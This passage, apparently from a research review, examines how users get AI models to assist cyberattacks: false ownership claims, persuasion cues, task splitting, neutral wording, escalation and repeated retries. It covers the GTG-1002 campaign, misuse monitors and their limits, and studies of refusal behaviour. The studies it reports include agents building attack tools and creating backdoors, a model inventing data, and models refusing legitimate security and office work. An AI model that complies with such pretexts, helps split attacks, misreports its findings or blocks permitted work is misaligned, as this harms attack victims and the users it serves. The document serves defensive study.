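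Logs also rarely show whether a claim of ownership caused the model to comply, because they lack a comparison with the same request made without the claim. A few sessions come close to such a comparison, because the model first refused and then complied once the user repeated the claim. In many others, the user made the claim at the start, and the model might have complied without it. Some of the claims may also have been true, since Cisco Talos often couldn't tell whether someone doing security testing had a real client.

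Data from a provider covers more accounts but has a similar weakness. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, 80% of which had misused Claude Code. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques. They counted what the attackers used Claude for but didn't measure how often a false claim changed its answer. Anthropic's September report describes its cases as notable rather than typical. The report found no malicious cyber activity on the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so its cyber cases are little help in judging how those models respond to a pretext.

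### Persuasion experiments

Experiments can supply the missing comparison, and several use methods from research on how people deceive one another. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) describes principles that social engineers exploit. People follow someone who seems to be an expert or in charge (authority), which is why a fraudulent email may carry a bank's name. They lower their guard when others appear to be doing the same thing (social proof), and they feel bound by a step they have already taken (commitment). If models respond to the same cues, a pretext might work on them for some of the same reasons.

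In an early test, reported in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including appeals to authority and misrepresentation, the closest of these to a pretext. They trained a model to rewrite harmful questions using each technique. GPT-3.5 refused all 42 questions when they were asked plainly but answered many of the rewritten versions. Logical argument and appeals to authority were among the most effective techniques, while threats generally did poorly.

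In a second experiment, the researchers tried 40 techniques in turn on each of 50 harmful requests, repeating the full set up to ten times. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 92–94% of the requests. Two early Claude models gave none in a shorter test of three rounds. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasion makes GPT-4o mini more likely to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted drug. Across 28,000 conversations, the study compared prompts that used one of seven principles of persuasion with matching prompts that did not. Using a principle raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. One of the researchers was Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose book made the seven principles well known.

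*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, has since replaced that one. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. The study covered six regulated substances, with 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

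| Principle | What it appeals to | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier step | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise or similarity | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | What others do | 57% | 76% |
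| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The size of the increase, however, depends heavily on the wording, and Meincke and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the principles. In one test with Claude Haiku 4.5, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, compliance went from 6% to 66% when the request came from the user's supposed sister instead of a stranger. The researchers also chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This makes changes easier to detect, but the averages therefore don't describe how these models respond to dangerous requests in general.

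The increase was 16 percentage points in the later study and 39 in the earlier one. Newer models may be more resistant, and their written reasoning sometimes identified an attempt at flattery. But the earlier study used a smaller model and included the much milder request for an insult, so the two figures don't measure progress on the same task.

These experiments support only part of the comparison with social engineering. Someone who gives an employee a password because of a false story believes that story. In the 2026 test of authority, the prompt described an imaginary scene in which Marie Curie, who died in 1934, asked the question. A model could comply with this prompt without believing that she was present. The researchers suggest that models have learned from human writing that people defer to experts and favour relatives, and that training on human feedback then rewards models for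 cooperating. If so, a cue can make a model more compliant without changing its view of the facts. The bulk-mail claim worked differently, because it changed a fact the model's objection depended on.

Mentioning authority doesn't always make a model more willing to comply, as the defenders in Campbell and colleagues' study found. All three persuasion studies tested chat, where the model could only give an answer. They didn't test whether the same kind of appeal would lead an agent to break into a server or send a million emails. The attackers' logs do record such actions, but there was no controlled comparison to isolate the effect of the claim.

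### Where the comparison with people fails

IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* likens the problem to training employees to resist social engineering, and suggests that training an AI is harder. An employee who doubts a caller can hang up and phone the head of sales on a number from the company directory. An agent usually can't make this kind of check unless somebody has built it a way to do so. When the models in the Cisco Talos logs asked for proof, they had to ask the user making the claim. A public bug-bounty page is useful evidence because the company itself publishes it, but the user can forge a letter of authorisation.

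An employee may also remember that today's auditor claimed to be a supplier yesterday. A model may start a new session with no record of the last one, and Axios reports that some hackers opened new sessions partway through a task to get past restrictions. Memory could help an agent detect a changing story, but in the fraudster's case the user controlled the memory, and it preserved the false claim instead of the reasons to doubt it.

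Repeated attempts are risky for someone deceiving people, because each failed call may alert the staff. A model can face the same request hundreds of times without becoming more suspicious. Zeng and colleagues began a new session after each failed technique, so ten rounds allowed up to 400 attempts at one request. Suppose that each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

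1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt has only about a 0.6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 400 attempts is 92%. GPT-4 had already given harmful answers to 88% of the requests within the first 120 attempts, so the real chances varied from one request to another. But the calculation shows how a model that refuses nearly every time can still give a harmful answer to someone who keeps asking.

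Providers can make repeated attempts riskier by watching for them across an account, but only if they notice them in time. In the Mexican case, the hacking had gone on for about a month by the time Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts.

An attacker who fails with one model can also try another. A Spanish-speaking hacker in the Cisco Talos collection spent a long time arguing with a model that refused to look for weaknesses in an app, then switched to one without safeguards. That model did the work, and the hacker no longer needed a pretext.

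Every copy of a model has the same training, so a pretext that works in one session has a fair chance of working in many others, whereas a story that fools one employee may not fool another with different experience or temperament. Shared training also gives developers an advantage that employers lack, because a successful correction reaches every copy of the retrained model at once. Anthropic told Claims Journal that it feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude.

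## Hiding the purpose of a task

A user can also get past a refusal by hiding what the work is for, without telling the model anything false. In task splitting, the user divides the job so that no single part shows what the whole job is. With neutral wording, the user describes what the model should do but not why. In gradual escalation, the user starts with an acceptable job and changes it a little at a time.

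Suppose the clerk who wants the customer records gives up on the story about the auditors and tries requests that contain no false statements. The clerk could ask on Monday for a list of the database's tables and on Tuesday for a script that copies a table. The clerk could also ask the agent to copy a table to a certain folder without mentioning whose folder it is, or ask how many customers live in each town and then ask for those customers' names.

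If a developer and the clerk both ask for the same script, a check that judges one request at a time must either allow both or block both. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better classification of single requests can't solve this problem, because the harm lies in the combination of requests.

Neutral wording removes the words a filter could use to infer a request's purpose. The request that remains often describes a dual-use task. An administrator and a thief could both ask an agent to test whether a list of passwords still works, and both would be describing the task accurately.

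In gradual escalation, the last request may be one the model would have refused at the start. But late requests, such as an instruction to run the same test on more accounts, are often short and depend on what came before, so each looks like a small change to work already under way when read alone. A check that covers the whole conversation can detect the escalation, but the earlier steps may also make the model more likely to continue, as appeals to commitment did in the persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues.

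Cisco Talos found a clear case of escalation in the logs of the Brazilian Portuguese-speaking operator. After a demonstration that a website's login system could be tested with many guesses at once, the operator asked for a version that would find real passwords. The agent turned the demonstration into a reusable tool and left it running in the background. When the tool found no passwords, the operator asked for larger batches. The logs record about 1.9 million guesses, none successful. Demonstrating such a weakness is normal in a penetration test, and each later request changed the work only slightly.

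### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of task splitting is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes the campaign to GTG-1002, its name for what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

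The operators built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and assigned them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The framework kept track of the whole attack and used the results of one session to decide what to request in the next. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing.

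These two methods support each other. A story about defensive testing explains why someone would scan a network, but it would be harder to believe if the agent could see a complete plan for stealing secrets from 30 organisations. Splitting the task hides that plan, and the story explains any part that still looks suspicious.

Splitting up the work can't explain everything Claude did, however. According to Anthropic, Claude also created a backdoor account and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Those tasks look suspicious even in isolation. Either Claude believed the cover story for these tasks too, or it failed to recognise what it was doing.

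Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, judging by the speed, volume and pattern of its activity. People chose the targets, decided which data to take, and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attack and using stolen passwords. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

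The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but the operators had already had enough time to launch the campaign. Anthropic spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. It also improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Doubts about the evidence

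Within a day of this account's publication, Mike Bell, the founder of Suzu Labs, wrote in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* that it still lacked corroboration from victims, governments or independent researchers. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it traced the campaign to China. Bell wanted technical traces that other researchers could examine, statements from the affected organisations and more detail about how Anthropic detected the activity. China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking.

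Bell also quoted a rate of "thousands of requests per second" and asked how the group had paid for so much use and initially avoided detection. Anthropic's full report gives a much lower rate, as does the company statement quoted by Fortune (2025), which describes "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The cost is much easier to explain at a few requests per second.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, mentions both the split tasks and the invented personas in its entry for the campaign. The entry adds little independent support because it cites the same source for every technique it lists.

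Much of the criticism concerned the 80–90% figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University called much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen thought the campaign looked like "a hybrid model", with people supervising the critical decisions, and cited Claude's errors as a reason to doubt that it had worked so independently. Anthropic had already conceded that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its results. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

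The disagreement depends partly on how one measures the work. In Anthropic's example, Claude did nearly all of the work as measured by time, but the operator decided whether to attack. A campaign can be 90% automated by that measure and still depend on people for its most important decisions.

Commentators disagreed less about the task splitting. Ajao listed it among the details that "ring true", and Mitrokotsa thought the attackers had got past Claude's restrictions mainly by splitting up malicious tasks and presenting them as legitimate tests. Anthropic's report shows that this combination worked on Claude in 2025, but it contains neither the prompts nor any comparison that would separate the effect of splitting from that of the cover story.

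### Refusals that came late or not at all

A model that is slow to recognise a harmful purpose may supply what the user needs before it does so. For example, one operator in the Cisco Talos collection was building tools for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic from many devices. The operator initially claimed to be testing protection for home networks. The model asked some questions about the target and then built the software, although the operator was already calling the tests attacks.

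The operator then complained that bots weren't connecting properly and mentioned Android televisions. As the operator asked for more changes and the number of connected devices became clear, the model began to object. The operator, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions, insisted that the devices were virtual machines and the traffic was simulated. The model kept objecting, but it had already delivered the basic tool. The logs don't show whether the operator planned to reveal the purpose gradually or revealed it by accident while trying to fix faults.

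The late objections still had some value because each one delayed the operator, who knew little about programming and needed the model's help with repairs. A more skilled user could have taken the basic tool and finished the work alone.

The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins unattended over several months, divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written playbooks, each for a separate stage. They also favoured neutral wording in the agents' instructions. No agent was given the overall aim, so none could refuse the whole job. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, Oasis Security also analysed the toolkit.

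Cisco Talos found that the operators had broken into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and saw little or no sign that any model had objected. That doesn't prove that splitting the work prevented refusals, since the recovered files may be incomplete and the models might have accepted the whole job too. Dividing work among specialised agents is also ordinary engineering. But the design would have limited the effect of even a correct refusal, because the other agents would have had no more reason to stop than before.

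### Combining weak evidence

A provider can learn more by considering requests together than separately. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an honest user to send a certain request. One such request raises the probability that its sender is an attacker from 0.1% to about 0.15%.

If a user sends ten different requests, each with this likelihood ratio, and they are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. The combined likelihood ratio is 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 57.7, and the probability is

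57.7 / (57.7 + 999) ≈ 5.5%

| Independent requests | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.75% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 5.5% |
| 15 | 438 | 30% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 77% |

Each request alone gives the provider almost no evidence that the user is an attacker, but ten of them together make the user about 55 times as likely to be one as a user chosen at random. Checking a whole session can therefore reveal a pattern that checking each request separately cannot.

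Even so, about 945 of every 1,000 users with this record would be innocent, so a provider that banned them all would lose about 17 honest customers for every attacker it removed. A 5.5% probability could justify a closer look, but it is poor grounds for a ban.

The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that among honest users, and separately among attackers, sending one makes the others no more likely. This is rarely true of real work. An honest tester who lists a website's software will probably look up its known flaws too, because both steps belong to the same job. If the ten requests always came together, in honest and malicious work alike, the last nine would add no information and the probability would stay at 0.15%. If they amounted to only three independent pieces of evidence, the probability would be about 0.34%, and a monitor that multiplied all ten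 ratios would overstate it about sixteenfold.

Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. Many honest users copy databases, and many delete old logs, but few may copy a customer database and then delete the record of the copying. If so, the combination is more suspicious than the separate ratios suggest. A monitor that only adds up scores for individual requests would miss this, so it also needs to assess their combined effect.

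### Experiments on detecting split tasks

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared checks on single prompts with checks on a user's history. They took biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refused and used another model to split them into harmless-looking questions. They did the same with questions that the leading models readily answered, then tested whether a detector could identify which group a prompt came from. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

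Llama Guard 3, a standard safety filter, scored 0.60 on the split questions and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks, including split questions from the same source, raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. Split questions were still harder to detect.

The researchers then simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. For each user, the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts, and a model judged them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the larger Llama 3 70B was the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the specially trained Llama Guard. Past prompts seem to help most when the judging model is good at finding what they have in common. However, false alarms rose considerably for every classifier tested when the simulated attackers mixed in many harmless questions.

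An agent's actions can give a monitor more information than the user's questions do. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. The collection included 582 harmful jobs, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless jobs for comparison. It also covered prompt injection, which the best monitors detected more reliably than the split jobs.

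They measured both whether and when a monitor raised the alarm. An alarm counts as timely if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts an email at message 14 to trick people into giving up their passwords, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A timely alarm would therefore come between messages 25 and 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt harmless work, and one at message 71 would be too late.

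The results below are for split jobs, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor and false alarms limited to 10% of harmless jobs. The researchers chose the best alarm threshold separately for each column.

| What the monitor does | Harmful jobs flagged at any time | Harmful jobs flagged in time |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
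| Reads the conversation and judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out relevant passages and then judges them | 93% | 50% |

Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often in response to preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. An early alarm could be useful if the provider responds by monitoring more closely, but if the provider stops the job, it does so before the agent has done anything wrong. Counting alarms up to four messages early as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors that the researchers examined this way.

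Even the monitor that read one message at a time flagged most harmful jobs, whereas monitoring single prompts worked poorly in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, but the two monitors read different things. A question about biology may never reveal its purpose, while an agent that carries out a whole harmful job must eventually take a revealing action, such as sending stolen passwords. If the user takes the agent's answers and completes the last step elsewhere, the monitor never sees that action.

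The monitors also handled refusals badly. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts. The agent had acted correctly in them, though a provider might still want to know that somebody had made the request.

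Misuse is rarer outside a benchmark. If 1 job in 1,000 were harmful and a monitor flagged 10% of harmless jobs, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be correct. The monitors might also catch less misuse by real attackers, because the main tests used fixed transcripts. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools' results for the split jobs.

### Requests that a provider cannot link

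Monitoring a user's history works only if the provider knows which requests come from the same person. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of code. One person may control all three and combine the pieces elsewhere, or three strangers may each need one piece. Sun and colleagues proved that if the provider's records look the same in both cases, a monitor that relies on those records can't tell them apart. Understanding the requests better doesn't help, because the monitor still can't determine who receives the answers.

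This creates a trade-off between stopping attacks and serving honest users. In the simplest case, the attacker tries each request once, and nothing distinguishes it from honest requests for the same thing. The lowest attack success rate that any monitor can guarantee across all the protected tasks is then

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

where *B* is the expected number of honest requests that the monitor blocks, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Cutting the success rate to half therefore means blocking half of *D*. In one test with 365 honest requests, *D* was 91, so stopping every attack meant blocking a quarter of them.

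The trade-off improves if honest users return under recognisable accounts and attackers don't, because an unfamiliar account is then itself evidence of an attack. In one such arrangement, a monitor could stop every attack while blocking only about 0.8% of honest requests for the same functions. But this advantage largely disappeared once attackers could retry.

To test practical monitors, the researchers built 91 cybersecurity programming tasks and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions that the attacks needed. They allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. In the main test, the best practical monitor within both limits let about 98% of attacks succeed. A monitor given the exact function each request would supply stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the harmless requests for those functions. An idealised monitor that was also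 given the identity of whoever would combine the answers stopped every attack without blocking any harmless requests.

The tasks and matching requests were synthetic, so the experiment can't show how often real attackers leave no usable link between their accounts. GTG-1002 used more than one account, but Anthropic still connected enough of the activity to map the campaign.

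## What refusals respond to

Most kinds of evasion depend on what makes a model refuse. An exception is splitting a job across unlinked accounts, which can defeat even a monitor that understands every request. Neutral wording helps if models react to alarming words, and a pretext helps if they react to the user's stated purpose. Neither would help much if refusals depended only on the real situation, such as who owns a server and whether the owner has agreed to a test. But an agent can observe only part of that situation, so its refusals depend at least partly on how the user describes it.

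### The 2023 explanation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. One is that a model has competing objectives, because developers train it to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. If a user gives a good reason for a restricted request, refusing seems unhelpful, and the training to help may outweigh the training to be safe. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes claims that a request is for research or education as an example of competing objectives. The same category would also cover many of the pretexts in the attackers' logs.

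Wei and colleagues called the other reason mismatched generalisation. A model acquires its abilities from a huge and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore interpret requests in forms that its safety training never covered, and may answer them as if they were harmless.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by designing jailbreaks around them and trying the jailbreaks on models including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts, though these success rates are now out of date. When the researchers changed the part of an attack that the explanation treats as essential, the harmful answers stopped. That supports the explanation, although an attack can also succeed for other reasons. Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem of competing objectives, because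 it comes from what developers train a model to do.

Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the causes as "insufficiently understood" and called the two reasons a prominent hypothesis. The later *Generalization Limits* study supports the second reason more directly, reporting new experimental evidence that safety training fails on unfamiliar attacks.

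Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found this in small, older open models. The researchers trained a model to refuse harmful requests, then removed the harmful part of each training request. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for instance, contains an ordinary request for help making a video. One model refused about 4% of these cleaned-up requests before the training, and all of them after training on harmful examples alone. Adding harmless examples with four times the weight of the harmful ones reduced this only to 71%. The refusal rate fell further, to 45%, when the researchers reworded the cleaned-up requests to be less like the originals.

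The model had apparently learned to associate refusal with harmless wording that happened to appear in harmful requests. Xue and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing harmless training examples that resembled the harmful ones. Refusals of school mathematics questions fell from 96% to 1%, although the model still refused more than half of the requests in two harder harmless sets. The change also raised the share of harmful requests that got through, from about 1% to 8% on one set.

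### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

Security work is a good test of whether real models make similar mistakes, because defenders have to discuss attacks. Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All the prompts were legitimate, but the three 2024 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama least often, at 6.6%.

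| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authority | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authority | 11.6% |
| The same tasks after removal of the statement | 13.7% |

Attack vocabulary meant any of 11 terms, such as "exploit" and "payload". Campbell and colleagues describe the prompts with and without these terms as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted real requests by keyword and did not match them in pairs, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of work. The models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and none about analysing logs, and a student who analyses malware is more likely to need the word "payload". Differences in the tasks could explain some of the gap between the refusal rates of 30.5% and 11.2%.

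The evidence about authority is better because the researchers resubmitted the tasks without the statement about authority. At face value, the statement accounts for about 8 points of the 10-point difference in refusal rates between the two groups, and the tasks account for the other 2. But the published rates imply that only about 130 prompts contained such a statement, so removing it prevented roughly ten refusals.

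Some of those refusals might not have recurred even with the original wording, because models can answer the same prompt differently each time. The researchers describe rewording refused prompts but don't report retrying the original wording, which would have shown how many of these prompts succeed by chance. In their published example, the new version also describes the purpose of the work slightly differently.

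Prompts with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authority had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, compared with 28.7% for prompts with attack vocabulary alone. The rates imply that only about ten prompts had both features, so this large difference may not reflect a large effect.

The method of counting refusals also makes the results less certain. A program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, including warnings that something could be misused. An answer that helped the student but included such a warning could count as a refusal. When three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, whereas the program counted 50%. The true refusal rates are therefore probably lower than the published ones. If models add more warnings when a prompt mentions attacks or permission, the program would also exaggerate the differences between groups.

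The same search for stock phrases could make the opposite error with newer models and miss many of their refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that 72% of GPT-4o's flat refusals used an identical sentence, while newer models varied their wording and explained their reasons more.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why a statement of authority might backfire. It may draw attention to a task's sensitivity, or models may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks. That association would be reasonable if attackers claim authority much more often than defenders do, but the competition data can't show whether they do, because it contains no attackers' requests.

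### Words or meaning

Campbell and colleagues also tested whether refusals depend on particular words or on the meaning of the whole prompt. They used embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A classifier given only a prompt's embedding predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.827. One given only whether the prompt contained attack vocabulary or a statement of authority scored 0.572, little better than guessing.

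Refused prompts also tended to be similar in meaning. On average, models had refused 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered prompt. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests whose meaning is close to harmful content, and that a simple list of forbidden words can't explain the pattern.

The second part of that conclusion is well supported, but keywords scored low partly because they were rare. The published rates imply that attack vocabulary appeared in only about 5% of prompts, and that about seven in eight refusals involved prompts without it. A rare word can nearly triple the chance of a refusal and still predict few refusals. Embeddings reflect vocabulary as well as meaning, so words outside the list of 11 may also have contributed to the result.

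In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) separated alarming wording from actual harm more directly, although with very small open models. Kwon sorted existing prompts into four groups of 120 by whether they were harmful and whether they sounded alarming. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) gave these results.

| Prompts | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
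|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% refused | 100% refused |
| Harmless | 59% refused | 8% refused |

Qwen refused every harmful request, including the plainly worded ones, so the test could not have detected a small effect of wording. Kwon repeated the test with SmolLM2, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming wording and 59% of those with plain wording, but only 12% of harmless requests with alarming wording. For both models, harm affected refusals more than wording did, and alarming wording mostly caused over-refusal. The Qwen figures probably exaggerate the over-refusal, because the two groups of harmless requests came from different collections.

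The harmful requests in this experiment were recognisable as harmful from their wording, whereas a request to test a website could come from a defender or an intruder. A model that recognises harm perfectly in Kwon's test could still be unable to tell the defender's request from the intruder's.

Whether a model refuses a text also depends on what the user wants done with it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* compared 12 kinds of task, including replying to a text, continuing it and labelling its parts of speech, and found that models refused the same text for some tasks but not others. Stated purpose can have a similar effect, since models treated Irregular's two prompts differently even though the requested actions were identical. Refusals therefore respond to the description of the whole request, which the user usually writes, and not just to individual words.

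### Practice pages and real websites

An agent can sometimes check that description by investigating the target, as Jones and colleagues recommend. Their *Cybersecurity Refusal Framework* divides targets into three classes.

| Class | Targets | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Government, healthcare, power grids and transport | Always refuse |
| Yellow | Everything not in the other classes | Decide from the context |
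| Green | Hacking competitions and dummy sites on the user's own machine | Always help |

Red targets are those where an unauthorised test could cause catastrophic harm. A user's claim of permission makes no difference for these targets, which removes the incentive to lie. But hospitals pay people to test their security, and the rule would deny those testers an agent's help. Jones and colleagues present the list as a starting point and acknowledge that most security work currently falls in the yellow class.

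All the tasks in their experiment concerned red targets, at three levels of realism. The easy level used bare practice pages with deliberate weaknesses. The medium level placed more detailed practice pages within real websites, so an agent exploring the site would find genuine content around them. At the hard level, agents explored unaltered websites and planned a security test but did not carry it out. Each model tried every task five times. The table gives results for agents that saw the real websites' addresses.

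| Model | Refused at easy level | Refused at medium level | Refused at hard level | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% | 74% |
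| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% | 2% |

The utility score rises with skill and falls with refusals. It covers only the easy pages, where a refusal is a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero, regardless of its skill, because it refused everything. Nemotron refused almost nothing but scored almost as low because it found few weaknesses.

A high score doesn't mean that an agent has good judgement, because an agent that never refused anything would get the highest score its skill allowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to that. Jones and colleagues attribute its score to a general reluctance to refuse, and consider the model riskier for the same reason. The score is useful only alongside a measure of what the agent does when it should refuse.

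At the medium level, Jones and colleagues wanted agents to examine the website, recognise that it was real and then refuse, but agents did so in only 18 of 800 runs. The researchers summarise the wider result in a conference abstract by saying that six of the eight models refused 0% of the time. In the full results, however, three of those six never refused and the other three refused in at most 5% of runs.

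More than 80 runs at this level ended in a refusal, but in most of them the agent hadn't examined the site first. GPT-5.2 refused in 62 of its 100 runs and examined the site first in only 13 of those. Either kind of refusal protects the website's owner equally well. The count of 18 runs therefore includes only refusals made for the right reason and understates how often agents refused.

### Why realism may not be the cause

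Several models refused to attack harmless pages and then agreed to work on real websites, which is the reverse of what a developer would want. The researchers changed the prompts as well as the websites, so this result doesn't show that realistic surroundings made the agents less cautious.

At the easy level, the prompt asked the agent to find and exploit weaknesses. At the medium level, it described a professional assessment with a defined scope and rules about what the agent could test. Jones and colleagues added these limits so that agents would attack only the practice pages. The hard level kept the scope and rules but asked for a plan instead of an attack, which is a milder request.

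The researchers didn't test the bare practice pages with the detailed prompt, or the real websites with the short one, so their results can't isolate the effect of realism. The detailed prompt seems more likely than the realism to have caused the low refusal rates at the hard level, because it gave the agents a reason to believe the work was legitimate. Jones and colleagues themselves largely attribute those rates to the change in the task. They conclude that misleading information about the setting or limits of the work is very effective at getting past these refusals.

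The models' own explanations are consistent with this. When the researchers asked models why they had complied, the scope and rules were among the most common reasons given. But the models wrote these explanations afterwards, so the explanations may not describe what caused the decision. At the hard level, 69% of the explanations mentioned a defensive purpose that the prompt had not stated.

The researchers also checked whether the agents knew that the websites were real by stopping the transcript after the agent's first look at the target and asking whether it was a live site or a test. At the hard level, models correctly identified live sites between 44% and 98% of the time, depending on the model, yet they almost always carried on with the task. Recognising a live site was therefore not enough to produce a refusal. Professional testers routinely work on live websites, and the prompt implied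 that this was such a job, so the agents hadn't necessarily ignored what they found. Continuing was wrong only under the rule that red targets are always off limits, which the prompts didn't mention.

### When the agent knows who has permission

These studies leave open whether models would make better decisions if they had reliable facts about permission. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi et al., 2026) tested this with ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 135 pairs of office tasks, such as sending a client's contact list to somebody. The two tasks in a pair had the same request and differed only in a fact supplied by the surrounding software, such as whether the user was allowed to see the file. A model passed only if it did the permitted task and did not do the forbidden one.

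Without these facts, the two tasks in each pair looked identical. Models carried out both tasks in 55% of the pairs and passed 5.8%, through random variation in their answers. Reliable information prevented many forbidden actions: with the full set of facts, models carried out both tasks in about 14% of the pairs and passed 49%.

Giving models the facts helped much less with permitted tasks. Models still failed 37% of these, about the same as without the facts. Some failures had other causes, such as running out of turns, but when a model gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive. A typical objection was "this is HR data", even though the user was allowed to use it. Siu and colleagues thus found that genuine permission often fails to overcome a model's reaction to the subject, a problem similar to the one the students had in the competition, though these models were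 much newer.

### Why claims of authority seem to work both ways

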